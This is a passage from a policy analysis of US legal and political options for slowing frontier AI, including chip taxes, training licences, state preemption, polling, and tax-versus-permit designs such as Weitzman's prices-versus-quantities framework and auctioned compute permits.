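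According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats from January 2027. If they all agreed, they could pass a chip tax alone but would need at least four Republican senators to pass a licensing bill. President Trump could veto either bill, and Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him if every member voted.

### Congress's power to require a licence

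A licensing law would rest on Congress's power to regulate commerce with foreign countries and among the states. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court ruled that this power covered marijuana that patients grew and used at home, because home-grown marijuana could affect the national market. Regulating a training run on thousands of imported chips would be much easier to defend, even if the developer never sells the model. Under *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the health insurance case, Congress can't use the commerce power to make people buy something, but that limit wouldn't help a developer that had chosen to train a model.

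Criminal penalties need clear definitions, because people must be able to tell in advance what a law prohibits. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is definite, but the Sanders–Casar bill's clause on "precursor" systems is less clear. If prosecutors sought a prison sentence because a model had the capacity to deceive people, the defendant could argue that nobody could tell which models the clause covered.

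### Whether training is protected speech

Developers might also argue that a licence violates the First Amendment. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licence was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. But the court withdrew the decision so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.

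Other judges have accepted that code can be speech but still let governments control what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

Training is further from speech than publishing source code, because it consists of computation that nobody reads. A compute threshold also applies whatever opinions the finished model expresses. A court would therefore probably ask whether the licence served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. Preventing mass deaths is clearly important, so a developer challenging the licence would do better to argue that most of the models it covers are harmless.

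A developer would have a much stronger First Amendment case if officials could refuse a licence because of a model's political views. A ban on publishing weights would also be harder to defend than a ban on training, because researchers publish weights to share their work. Courts haven't settled whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

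If courts did treat licensing as a prior restraint, officials would have to decide applications quickly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide promptly and to give film-makers fast access to a judge. Under the same rule, a department that licensed AI couldn't leave an application unanswered for six months.

Even a duty to publish information can raise a free speech problem. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A developer might similarly object to publishing its opinion of catastrophic risk. A requirement to report the size of a training run would be much easier to defend, because the size is a fact.

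A tax aimed at a few developers could face a First Amendment challenge. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that publications used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only 11 publishers had to pay in 1974. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983 because it singled out the press, and a few large publishers within it. If courts treated training as speech, a tax on five frontier developers would look a lot like Minnesota's. A flat tax on all accelerators would be safer because it would also apply to other users, such as weather forecasters and hospitals.

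### How much an agency may decide

Under the major questions doctrine, courts don't read vague language in a statute as giving an agency powers of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court has used this doctrine to stop the government from cancelling $430 billion of student debt and from imposing a vaccine mandate on 84 million people. Only three justices relied on it in the tariff case, while three others reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute.

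The doctrine would be a serious obstacle to an agency that tried to license AI training under an old law, such as one on unfair business practices. It would be a much smaller obstacle if a new law barred anyone from training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without the agency's approval, because that wording is clear.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller disputes over what a law's terms mean. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, but judges now decide the meaning themselves. Suppose a licence applies when the "compute used to train" a model passes 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ for training and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data. The model passes the threshold only if both count. Before 2024, an agency could have counted both if that was a reasonable reading. Now the developer can ask a judge to exclude the synthetic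 data, and the agency's view won't settle the matter. Congress can prevent this by defining the term or expressly letting the agency define it.

Congress must also give an agency some principle to follow, but the Court rarely finds that a law lacks one. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld the Federal Communications Commission's power to set the charges phone companies pay to subsidise service. A law that let officials adjust a compute threshold each year, or move a chip tax within a stated range, would therefore probably meet this requirement.

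A president acting without Congress has far less power. Biden had no AI law to rely on when he issued Executive Order 14110, so he based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information about industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

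### Whether state thresholds can stand

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. An executive order can't do this unless a federal law supports it. Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, instead told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal rules already preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such authority.

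No court has settled the dispute. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it with a milder one before a judge ruled. The compute thresholds in California and New York therefore stand for now.

Developers could also argue that a state burdens interstate commerce when it regulates models trained elsewhere. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakens that argument. The Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raise nearly all such pigs in other states. California could use that decision to defend rules on models sold there, but it would have a weaker case for a licence that covered training in Texas.

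Congress remains the main threat to state thresholds. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower and exempted state rules for AI users, child-protection laws and rules on the states' own purchasing. Trahan's November rewrite would override only state laws weaker than its own rules.

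Not all state officials want to regulate frontier training themselves. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that in November the National Governors Association asked Congress to let states protect consumers, workers and children, but to leave risks of national and international scope to the federal government. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, favours a similar division but objects to a three-year freeze on state laws because AI changes too fast, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Under the governors' division, a compute threshold for catastrophic risk would be mainly a federal matter.

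### Lawsuits and repeal

A policy can survive court challenges and still be easy for politicians to remove. The ratings below are rough estimates based on the cases above.

| Instrument | Resistance to lawsuits | Resistance to repeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat chip tax passed by Congress | High | Fairly low; a simple majority in the Senate can be enough |
| Chip tariff under Section 232 | Fairly high, if exports aren't the target | Very low; a president can end it |
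| Reporting duty in a federal law | Fairly high | High; repeal normally takes 60 Senate votes |
| Training licence in a federal law | Moderate | High, but officials can weaken it |
| Executive order | Low if it goes beyond existing law | Very low; a president can revoke it |
| State compute threshold | Moderate | Moderate; the state or Congress can remove it |

Even if the courts upheld a chip tax, Congress could later cut or repeal it. Congress cut the health insurance payment to zero through reconciliation five years after the Court upheld it. The same health law imposed a 2.3% excise tax on medical devices from 2013. Manufacturers lobbied hard against it, and Congress suspended it after three years and repealed it in 2019. Chip companies are richer than most device makers and would have more money at stake.

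A chip tax's revenue would make it somewhat harder to repeal. The Byrd rule generally doesn't allow a reconciliation bill to increase deficits beyond the years the budget covers, usually ten. To repeal a tax that raised $70 billion a year this way, opponents would have to find the same amount elsewhere or let the repeal expire, unless the Senate changed how it counted the cost. Federal programmes would also come to depend more on the revenue the longer the tax lasted.

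A licence would usually be harder to repeal than a tax, but easier for a president to weaken. The rule that keeps it out of a budget bill would normally keep its repeal out too, so opponents would need 60 Senate votes. If they won the presidency instead, a new head of the agency could approve every application on the day it arrived, or stop enforcing the law, as ATF did with silencers. To limit careless approvals, Congress could write the test for approval into the law and let outsiders sue. Courts would then have a standard to enforce, but an outsider would first have to show that the approval had harmed them, which is difficult when the harm is a small chance of a future disaster.

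## Who supports AI taxes and who supports safety licensing

A chip tax could pass Congress with Democratic votes alone if the president didn't veto it. But none of the main AI taxes Democrats have proposed is a tax on chips, and few of their sponsors say they want to slow AI. The sponsors mostly want money for workers who lose their jobs and for communities near data centers. People who do want to slow frontier AI have generally asked for safety rules, pauses or bans.

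### Taxes for jobs, fairness and local costs

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called in May 2026 for an excise on the energy that data centers use, citing layoffs, new tech billionaires and rising electricity bills (Warren 2026). In August Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced a similar tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Based on the earlier estimate of electricity use, the owner of an H100 would pay about $440 in tax over four years, or about 1.5% of the chip's price. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which would fund many local projects but hardly slow AI developers.

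Greg Casar, who sponsors the superintelligence ban in the House, also sponsors a tax on AI companies' sales. His AI Tax and Work Protection Act of August 2026 would charge a company 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is greater (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A company with $10 billion of AI revenue would owe at least $300 million. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would create jobs in areas such as housing and child care, and two large public-sector unions support the bill, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

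| Sponsor | What the proposal would tax | Where the money would go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warren | Energy used by data centers | Public services and jobs |
| Salinas | Data center electricity | Public lands, housing and infrastructure |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Data center operators' gross receipts | Mainly workers displaced by AI |
| Casar | Tokens or AI revenue | A federal jobs programme |
| Sanders | Half the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, once | A public wealth fund |
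| Sen. Mark Kelly | Contributions from leading AI companies | Retraining and infrastructure |

Casar (2026) comes closest to wanting a slowdown. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, he calls slower adoption by big companies "a feature as much as a bug" because it would delay layoffs and give workers time to adapt. But he is talking about how fast employers use AI, and his bill would let a developer train ever larger models without owing extra tax until it sold access to them.

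Some AI executives accept the fairness argument. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to Axios in 2025 that the government might take about 3% of the revenue from AI models. In January 2026 he wrote that AI could cause enough inequality to justify "a more robust tax policy", and warned billionaires that if they opposed a good one they would get "a bad version designed by a mob" (quoted in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested relying more on taxes on capital and exploring taxes on automated labour. Neither company answered when Fortune asked whether it supports the current proposals.

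Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, opposes the taxes. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," he told Roll Call. People worried about frontier AI would welcome the slowdown. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican behind the compulsory testing bill, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad".

The industry objects to higher costs and to the effect on where data centers are built, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association has raised both objections to extending the chip tariff to data centers. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, prefers taxing profits and fears that ending the fast tax write-offs for data centers would push construction abroad. According to Leddy, Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute also worries about driving data centers away but would end all their subsidies. Progressives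 and libertarians could therefore agree on withdrawing tax breaks, though they disagree about new taxes.

### Licences, pauses and bans

The strongest demands come mostly from people outside AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, and notes that he and Bannon also both oppose data centers.

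People inside the companies have asked for less. In their July 2026 letter, employees asked for the means to slow AI if needed, not for a slowdown now. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies on pace, and international cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. None of Amodei's three steps would require a company to get permission before training a model.

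Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability, but two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

Trump opposes robust regulation of any kind, and Nvidia has argued against treating chips as a point of control. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, told senators in 2023 that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction and that no country controlled a chokepoint in AI development. The second claim seems doubtful because only a small number of companies make the best accelerators, though Chinese alternatives may make it more accurate over time.

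Other opponents fear that licences would protect the leading companies. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. The economic reasoning is sound, because a fixed cost is a larger share of a smaller budget. If preparing a licence application cost $20 million whatever the size of the run, it would add a third to the cost of a run that uses up $60 million of chips, but only 0.3% to one that uses up $6 billion. A 25% chip tax would add the same proportion to both. A high licensing threshold would spare most small companies, but it wouldn't help a start-up trying to catch up with the leaders.

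Many voters share this suspicion of the industry's motives. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of adults said that rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public.

### Polls on safety rules

The most detailed recent poll is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June. Respondents chose between pairs of policies. One option was mandatory safety measures to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, and another was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

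| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |

Someone could quote one row of these figures to claim that most voters want a ban, or another row to claim that few do. The question about drug-style review is the closest to licensing, but it doesn't cover whether a developer should need permission to start training.

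In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This proposal differs from the temporary ban, but the gap between 82% and 21% probably also reflects the question format. People readily agree with a single reassuring statement but are choosier when offered an alternative.

Other surveys find large majorities for safety rules. Verasight (2026) asked 1,690 adults in June whether the federal government should be able to block the release of AI systems it considers risky, and about 80% said yes. A University of Maryland survey found that 78% favour letting the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 80% of 1,002 registered voters would put protecting the public ahead of promoting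 innovation. Fox's pollsters drew their sample at random from the voter file, which is more reliable than recruiting volunteers online, but their question was much vaguer.

### Polls on taxes

Support for taxing AI is broad but appears weaker than support for creating jobs. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a Blue Rose Research survey on 79 economic policies. Respondents read a short argument for and against each policy before choosing a side, with no undecided option. Most policies had more supporters than opponents, but those on jobs and training did significantly better than those on taxes.

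ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes an earlier AI survey by Blue Rose as a search for messages that would help Democrats. This is a reason to be careful with Blue Rose's absolute numbers, but less of a reason to doubt the ranking, since a Democratic pollster has no obvious motive to make taxes look less popular than training schemes.

Verasight also asked about Sanders's proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. It found 69% in favour, or 64% when the question mentioned Sanders. None of these figures measures support for a chip tax. Voters may like taking money from OpenAI but feel differently about a tax that raises the price of computing for hospitals and universities.

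### The November elections

AI mattered in the 2026 midterms, mostly because of data centers. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a "major" factor, and 76% opposed building one in their community (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers, including an outright ban in Ohio.

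People's reasons for opposing data centers were largely local. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centers in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. Building data centers far from where people live would satisfy many of these opponents without slowing AI.

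The AI Policy Institute's poll supports the same conclusion. 57% preferred a ban when the alternative was a local data center with no special AI rules, but support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative came with safety rules and job protections. The elections therefore gave Democrats a strong reason to regulate data centers, but a much weaker mandate for a chip tax or a training licence.

### A Democratic Congress under a Republican president

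From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote and which executives have to testify. They will also have more members who want strict rules. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, is joining the House. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill against models that can improve themselves, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

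Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto from Trump, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to join them. A token tax seems unlikely to attract that many. A safety bill has a better chance, since the FRONTIER Act already has 11 co-sponsors from both parties and more than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. But Republicans who support audits and incident reports may not support licensing.

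Democrats could also attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers from both parties are already trying this with limits on chip exports. This approach would work better for a narrow measure, such as a requirement to report large training runs, than for creating a new licensing department.

Recent agreement between the parties has tended to help data center construction. On 19 November the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines and make data centers pay for the energy they use. Trump praised it, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. The law would address voters' complaints about electricity bills and make it easier to build data centers.

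### Trump's "tremendous tax"

The next day, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that build data centers abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies* reports that he hadn't yet told his officials, so the threat is weak evidence that such a tax is coming.

It does show that Trump will threaten AI companies with a tax when it suits his aims. One aim here was to get them to build data centers in the United States. "We want them to build it here," he said. If every company did, the tax would raise nothing and the country would have more data centers. On its own, the tax would slow AI only if companies couldn't find enough land and power in the United States and cancelled projects as a result.

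The same penalty would help stop companies from going abroad to avoid a domestic chip tax, but nothing Trump said suggests he would accept such a tax.

### Votes for revenue and votes for safety

Some supporters of an AI tax expect it to win over people who would never vote to slow AI for safety. Navigator Research tested a similar idea by asking people about two replies to an argument for data centers. Support exceeded opposition by 44 points for a reply about protecting consumers and the environment and making tech companies "pay their fair share", but by only 4 points for a reply about trying to "slow or stop" construction.

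But the second message was a complaint about energy use, costs and billionaires, with nothing about safety or losing control of AI. Verasight asked the same sample about both safety and money, and more people supported letting the government block risky systems (about 80%) than taking half the companies' stock (69%). A milder tax might have had more support. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation. So safety arguments can win public support, at least in polls and for rules milder than a ban.

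In Congress, the revenue argument attracts some allies and puts off others. Public-sector unions have endorsed Casar's tax, which would fund jobs their members might fill. But all three representatives who introduced it are Democrats, and Republicans can easily dismiss an AI tax as a gift to China, as Rounds did. The clearest advantage of raising money is still that the bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, which matters more when a president is willing to sign it.

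AI companies also spend money to influence these votes. Super PACs can spend without limit on elections, and just the ones with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had put more than $55 million into the 2026 races by October, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). They backed candidates from both parties. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours AI safeguards, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund one that opposes strict state rules.

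### A government that needs the money

A government that came to rely on revenue from AI might stop wanting to slow it. Trump used a version of this argument to defend data centers on 20 November, telling Americans, "Make them pay you, make them pay your community, but don't shut them off." Critics of Sanders's fund, including some who want stricter AI rules, warn that owning the companies would give the government a financial reason to favour them, according to Realtid's *Amerikaner stöttar förslag om att tvinga till sig AI-aktier*.

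How serious this is depends on what the government taxes. Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth about $7 trillion. A safety law that reduced the companies' value by 10% would cost the public $700 billion on paper, and the loss would appear as soon as investors expected the law to pass. A chip tax that raised $72 billion a year would raise $18 billion less if licensing cut chip purchases by a quarter. Casar's tax would lose much less revenue at first, because developers could keep selling existing models during a pause in training.

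Something similar happened in American states with tobacco. Under a 1998 settlement, cigarette companies pay the states a yearly amount that depends partly on how many cigarettes they sell. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company said it might not be able to make its next settlement payment. More than 30 state attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, asked the court to reduce the bond.

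Yet the same states kept raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking in public places, and smoking kept declining. Congress also gave up its tax revenue from new CFCs when it ended most production. In both cases, nearly everyone accepted that the harm was real. The harm from frontier AI is still mostly a forecast, so a finance minister who needs the revenue would find it easier to doubt.

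## Designs that combine taxes, licence fees and tradable permits

Congress paired its tax on ozone-depleting chemicals with limits on production, and a law on frontier AI could similarly combine a charge on compute with a limit. A tax sets the added cost of compute and lets developers decide how much to use, while a limit sets how much they may use, at a cost that depends on how much more they want. If officials knew what every developer would pay for compute, they could get the same amount of training with either one. In practice they have to guess, and the harm from a wrong guess is different under a tax than under a limit.

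### When a limit does better than a price

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, derived a formula for how much better a price does than a limit:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

The formula is about something desirable, so for AI it has to describe restraint, meaning training compute that developers could have used but didn't. The symbols are:

- Δ, the average gain to society from using a price instead of a limit. If it is negative, the limit is better.
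- σ², the average squared error in officials' estimate of the marginal cost of restraint, which is what developers lose by giving up one more unit of compute.
- C″, how quickly that marginal cost rises as developers give up more.
- B″, how quickly the marginal benefit of restraint changes. It is normally negative, because each further unit prevents less harm than the one before.

If compute is in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, money is in units of $10 million, σ² = 4 and C″ = 1, officials are typically wrong about the marginal cost by 2, or $20 million per unit of compute. Under a tax, developers give up compute until the next unit would cost them more than the tax. They therefore give up 2 units less than planned if restraint costs $20 million a unit more than officials expected, and 2 units more if it costs $20 million a unit less. Being able to adjust in this way saves developers $20 million on average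 compared with a limit. But a 2-unit shortfall in restraint hurts outsiders more than a 2-unit excess helps them.

If B″ is −2, the swings cost outsiders $40 million on average, so Δ is −2 and the limit is better by $20 million. If B″ is −0.5, the swings cost them $10 million, so Δ is +1 and the price is better by $10 million. Δ can also depend heavily on C″. If B″ is −2 and C″ is 0.5, the same mistake about costs would move restraint by 4 units and Δ would be −12.

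Frontier AI resembles the first case if danger rises sharply at some capability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. It is better for officials to order that number than to offer airlines a price per flight, because people would die if too few airlines responded. Frontier AI resembles the second case if harm builds up gradually, as it might with fraud, where each improvement in AI makes scams a little more convincing.

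A danger that begins abruptly favours a limit only if officials have some idea where it begins. Suppose a disaster costing $100 billion happens once a training run passes a certain size, and officials think that size is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 100 units. Each extra unit then adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, or $1 billion of expected harm. This constant marginal harm favours a price. However, Weitzman thought that planners who were unsure of the cost and benefit curves would often prefer limits, because a badly chosen price can lead to much worse mistakes.

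With many developers, a price has the added advantage of shifting restraint to those with low costs. If five developers' costs varied independently, Δ in the first case, measured against a fixed quota for each developer, would rise from −2 to +1.2. Frontier developers use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together, which would bring Δ back towards −2. Letting developers trade their quotas would also shift restraint to those with low costs. Under the same assumptions, including independent costs, a tradable limit would beat the price by 0.4.

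*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), which Weitzman co-wrote, extends his analysis to governments that act separately. It finds that each government should apply the original test to its own costs and benefits, so the United States could sensibly choose a limit while the EU chose a tax. But the result assumes that uncertainties in different places are independent, which is doubtful when both governments regulate the same few companies.

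### A limit with a ceiling and a floor

In *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed combining tradable permits with charges. The government issues a fixed number of permits, and a company that exceeds its permits pays a set charge for each extra unit of pollution. This charge puts a ceiling on the permit price, because nobody will pay more than that for a permit. The government also pays a smaller set amount for each unused permit, which puts a floor under the price because nobody will sell one for less.

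*A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (2009) points out that a tax and a strict limit are both special cases of this scheme. If the floor and ceiling are the same, companies face one fixed price, which amounts to a tax. If the floor is zero and the ceiling is too high for anyone to pay, the number of permits is a strict limit. A well-chosen mixture therefore can't do worse than the better of the two, though officials have to choose the floor, the ceiling and the number of permits instead of a single number.

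Climate policy has produced two variations. *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (Murray, Newell and Pizer, 2008) suggests a reserve, which limits how many extra permits the government will sell at the ceiling price. Once the reserve runs out, the price can rise above the ceiling. *A Symmetric Safety Valve* (Burtraw, Palmer and Kahn, 2010) warns against a ceiling without a floor, because a ceiling does nothing when prices collapse. Prices collapsed in the EU's carbon market after governments issued too many permits.

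### A chip tax with refunds for inspected sites

A government could use a chip tax to bring data centers into a licensing system. Suppose an importer pays $7,500 on each of 100,000 accelerators and lists their serial numbers. To get a site licence, the data center that buys them must admit inspectors, keep records of large training runs and report any chips it moves. Each year that it passes inspection, the tax office refunds a quarter of the tax, or $187.5 million. After four such years, the data center has recovered the full $750 million. If chips go missing, the refunds on those chips stop.

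This design avoids the main problem with refunds for approved uses, because officials don't have to determine whether a chip was used for X-rays or language models. It also gives owners a reason to welcome inspections. Paying the refund in instalments matters because a company that got all its money back immediately could then resell the chips.

But the refund removes most of the tax's effect on licensed developers. They would lose only the use of their money for a few years, so the design would slow them only if the licence itself restricted training. A developer that valued secrecy could also give up the $750 million. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* has a stricter version, in which governments would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submitted to oversight.

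A full refund would also create a legal problem. If every site qualified, the tax would raise almost nothing and look like a penalty for operating without a licence. Refunding 80% would help because the government would keep $1,500 a chip, or $7.5 billion a year on 5 million chips, while owners could still gain $6,000 a chip from inspection. Because a refund is a tax benefit, Congress might be able to include it in a budget bill, though the Senate parliamentarian could still object to the inspection rules.

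### A fee that pays for the licensing body

Faivre and Cen list funding AI oversight as one of three strong reasons to tax AI, along with correcting harm and sharing AI's costs and gains more fairly. Governments struggle to compete with companies for people who can test advanced models, and a fee on developers could pay for such staff.

Suppose a licensing body needs $200 million a year, enough for 400 staff at $500,000 each. If developers apply to use a total of 10²⁸ FLOP that year and pay in proportion to their planned compute, the fee would be $200,000 per 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would owe $20 million, about 3% of the cost of the chips it uses up. Fees at this rate would barely slow developers, but they would give the licensing body twenty times the $10 million that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could receive for 2026.

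Developers might welcome the fee if it led to faster decisions. A three-month wait for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs up to $200 million in idle chips. If the fee paid for enough staff to cut the wait to one month, a developer that paid $20 million would save up to about $133 million in idle chips. American drug companies accepted a similar bargain in 1992. They pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees that help fund its reviewers, and the agency works to agreed deadlines. Reviews became much faster, though critics say the FDA also became too attentive to the companies that fund it.

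The FDA charges for applications even if it rejects them, and an AI regulator should do the same so that it doesn't earn more by approving them. But if the regulator stopped all large runs for a year, its fee income would fall to zero just when it needed inspectors to look for illegal runs. Congress could avoid this by giving the regulator a reserve or by funding part of its budget from general taxation.

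### Auctioned permits for large training runs

A permit system limits the total training compute that developers may use. Officials decide which runs need permits, set a cap for the year and auction the permits. Developers can then trade them. Before a run starts, the developer hands in enough permits to cover it, and inspectors later check how much compute the run used.

A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP a year, with each permit covering 10²⁵, would create 1,000 permits, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 100 of them. At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers had enough chips to perform about 7.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. If half went to research and training, and a tenth of that half to final training runs, those runs would use about 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The cap wouldn't affect the developers at first. But if their computing power tripled in a year, as the world's stock did in 2025, their final runs would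 need about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 1,200 permits.

Suppose this demand comes from five planned runs:

| Developer | Planned run (FLOP) | Permits wanted | Most it would pay per permit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 × 10²⁷ | 400 | $12 million |
| B | 3 × 10²⁷ | 300 | $8 million |
| C | 2 × 10²⁷ | 200 | $5 million |
| D | 2 × 10²⁷ | 200 | $3 million |
| E | 10²⁷ | 100 | $2 million |

The auction settles at $3 million a permit. A, B and C buy 900 between them, D buys the last 100 and halves its run, and E drops out. The government raises $3 billion. A chip tax would have to be about 50% to add the same cost to these runs, because each permit's worth of compute uses up about $6 million of chips. Officials running the auction don't have to work out that rate, because the bidding sets the permit price.

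Suppose a discovery makes larger models more profitable, so every developer wants twice as many permits and will pay twice as much for each. Without a price ceiling, the price rises to $16 million. A buys 800 permits, B buys the remaining 200, and total training stays at 10²⁸ FLOP. With a ceiling of $12 million, A and B want 1,400 permits, so the government has to sell 400 extra and total training is 40% above the cap. If the government has a reserve of only 100 extra permits, total training reaches 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the price rises to $16 million.

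A fixed cap would loosen every year as algorithms improved. If they improved threefold a year, officials would have to cut the 1,000 permits to about 111 after two years to hold effective compute steady. If they improved sixfold a year, officials would have to cut the permits to 28, about half of what a training run as large as Grok 4's would need.

Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, give a reason to think permits can handle such changes well. If companies can save permits for later, today's price reflects what they expect permits to be worth in the future, so news of a coming cut in permits raises the price at once. A government that updates its limits for the public good can use this to get the best result in every period, which it can't do with a price that stays fixed between updates. It would lose that benefit if it loosened the cap whenever developers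 lobbied for it.

Saving permits is also riskier for AI than for carbon. A ton of carbon dioxide does similar damage whether a factory emits it this year or next, but a developer that saved two years' permits could use them all on one training run of unprecedented size.

Trading raises the same problem within a single year. Ten runs of 10²⁷ FLOP together need as many permits as one run of 10²⁸, but the single larger run is more likely to produce a dangerous new ability. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the things they regulate aren't perfect substitutes. A separate limit on the size of any one run would deal with this.

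An auction also favours whoever has the most money. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective* (1977), Weitzman found that rationing works better when incomes are more unequal, and prices work better when needs vary more. A company with large advertising profits could outbid a start-up whose project was safer or more useful. Officials could set aside some permits for newcomers, though this would reduce revenue.

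A permit auction might pass Congress more easily than an ordinary licence. Reconciliation bills, which need only a simple majority in the Senate, have authorised auctions of radio frequencies since 1993, and an auction of training permits that raised billions might also qualify. The Senate parliamentarian could still decide that the money was incidental to a ban on training without a permit.

### Permits weighted by risk

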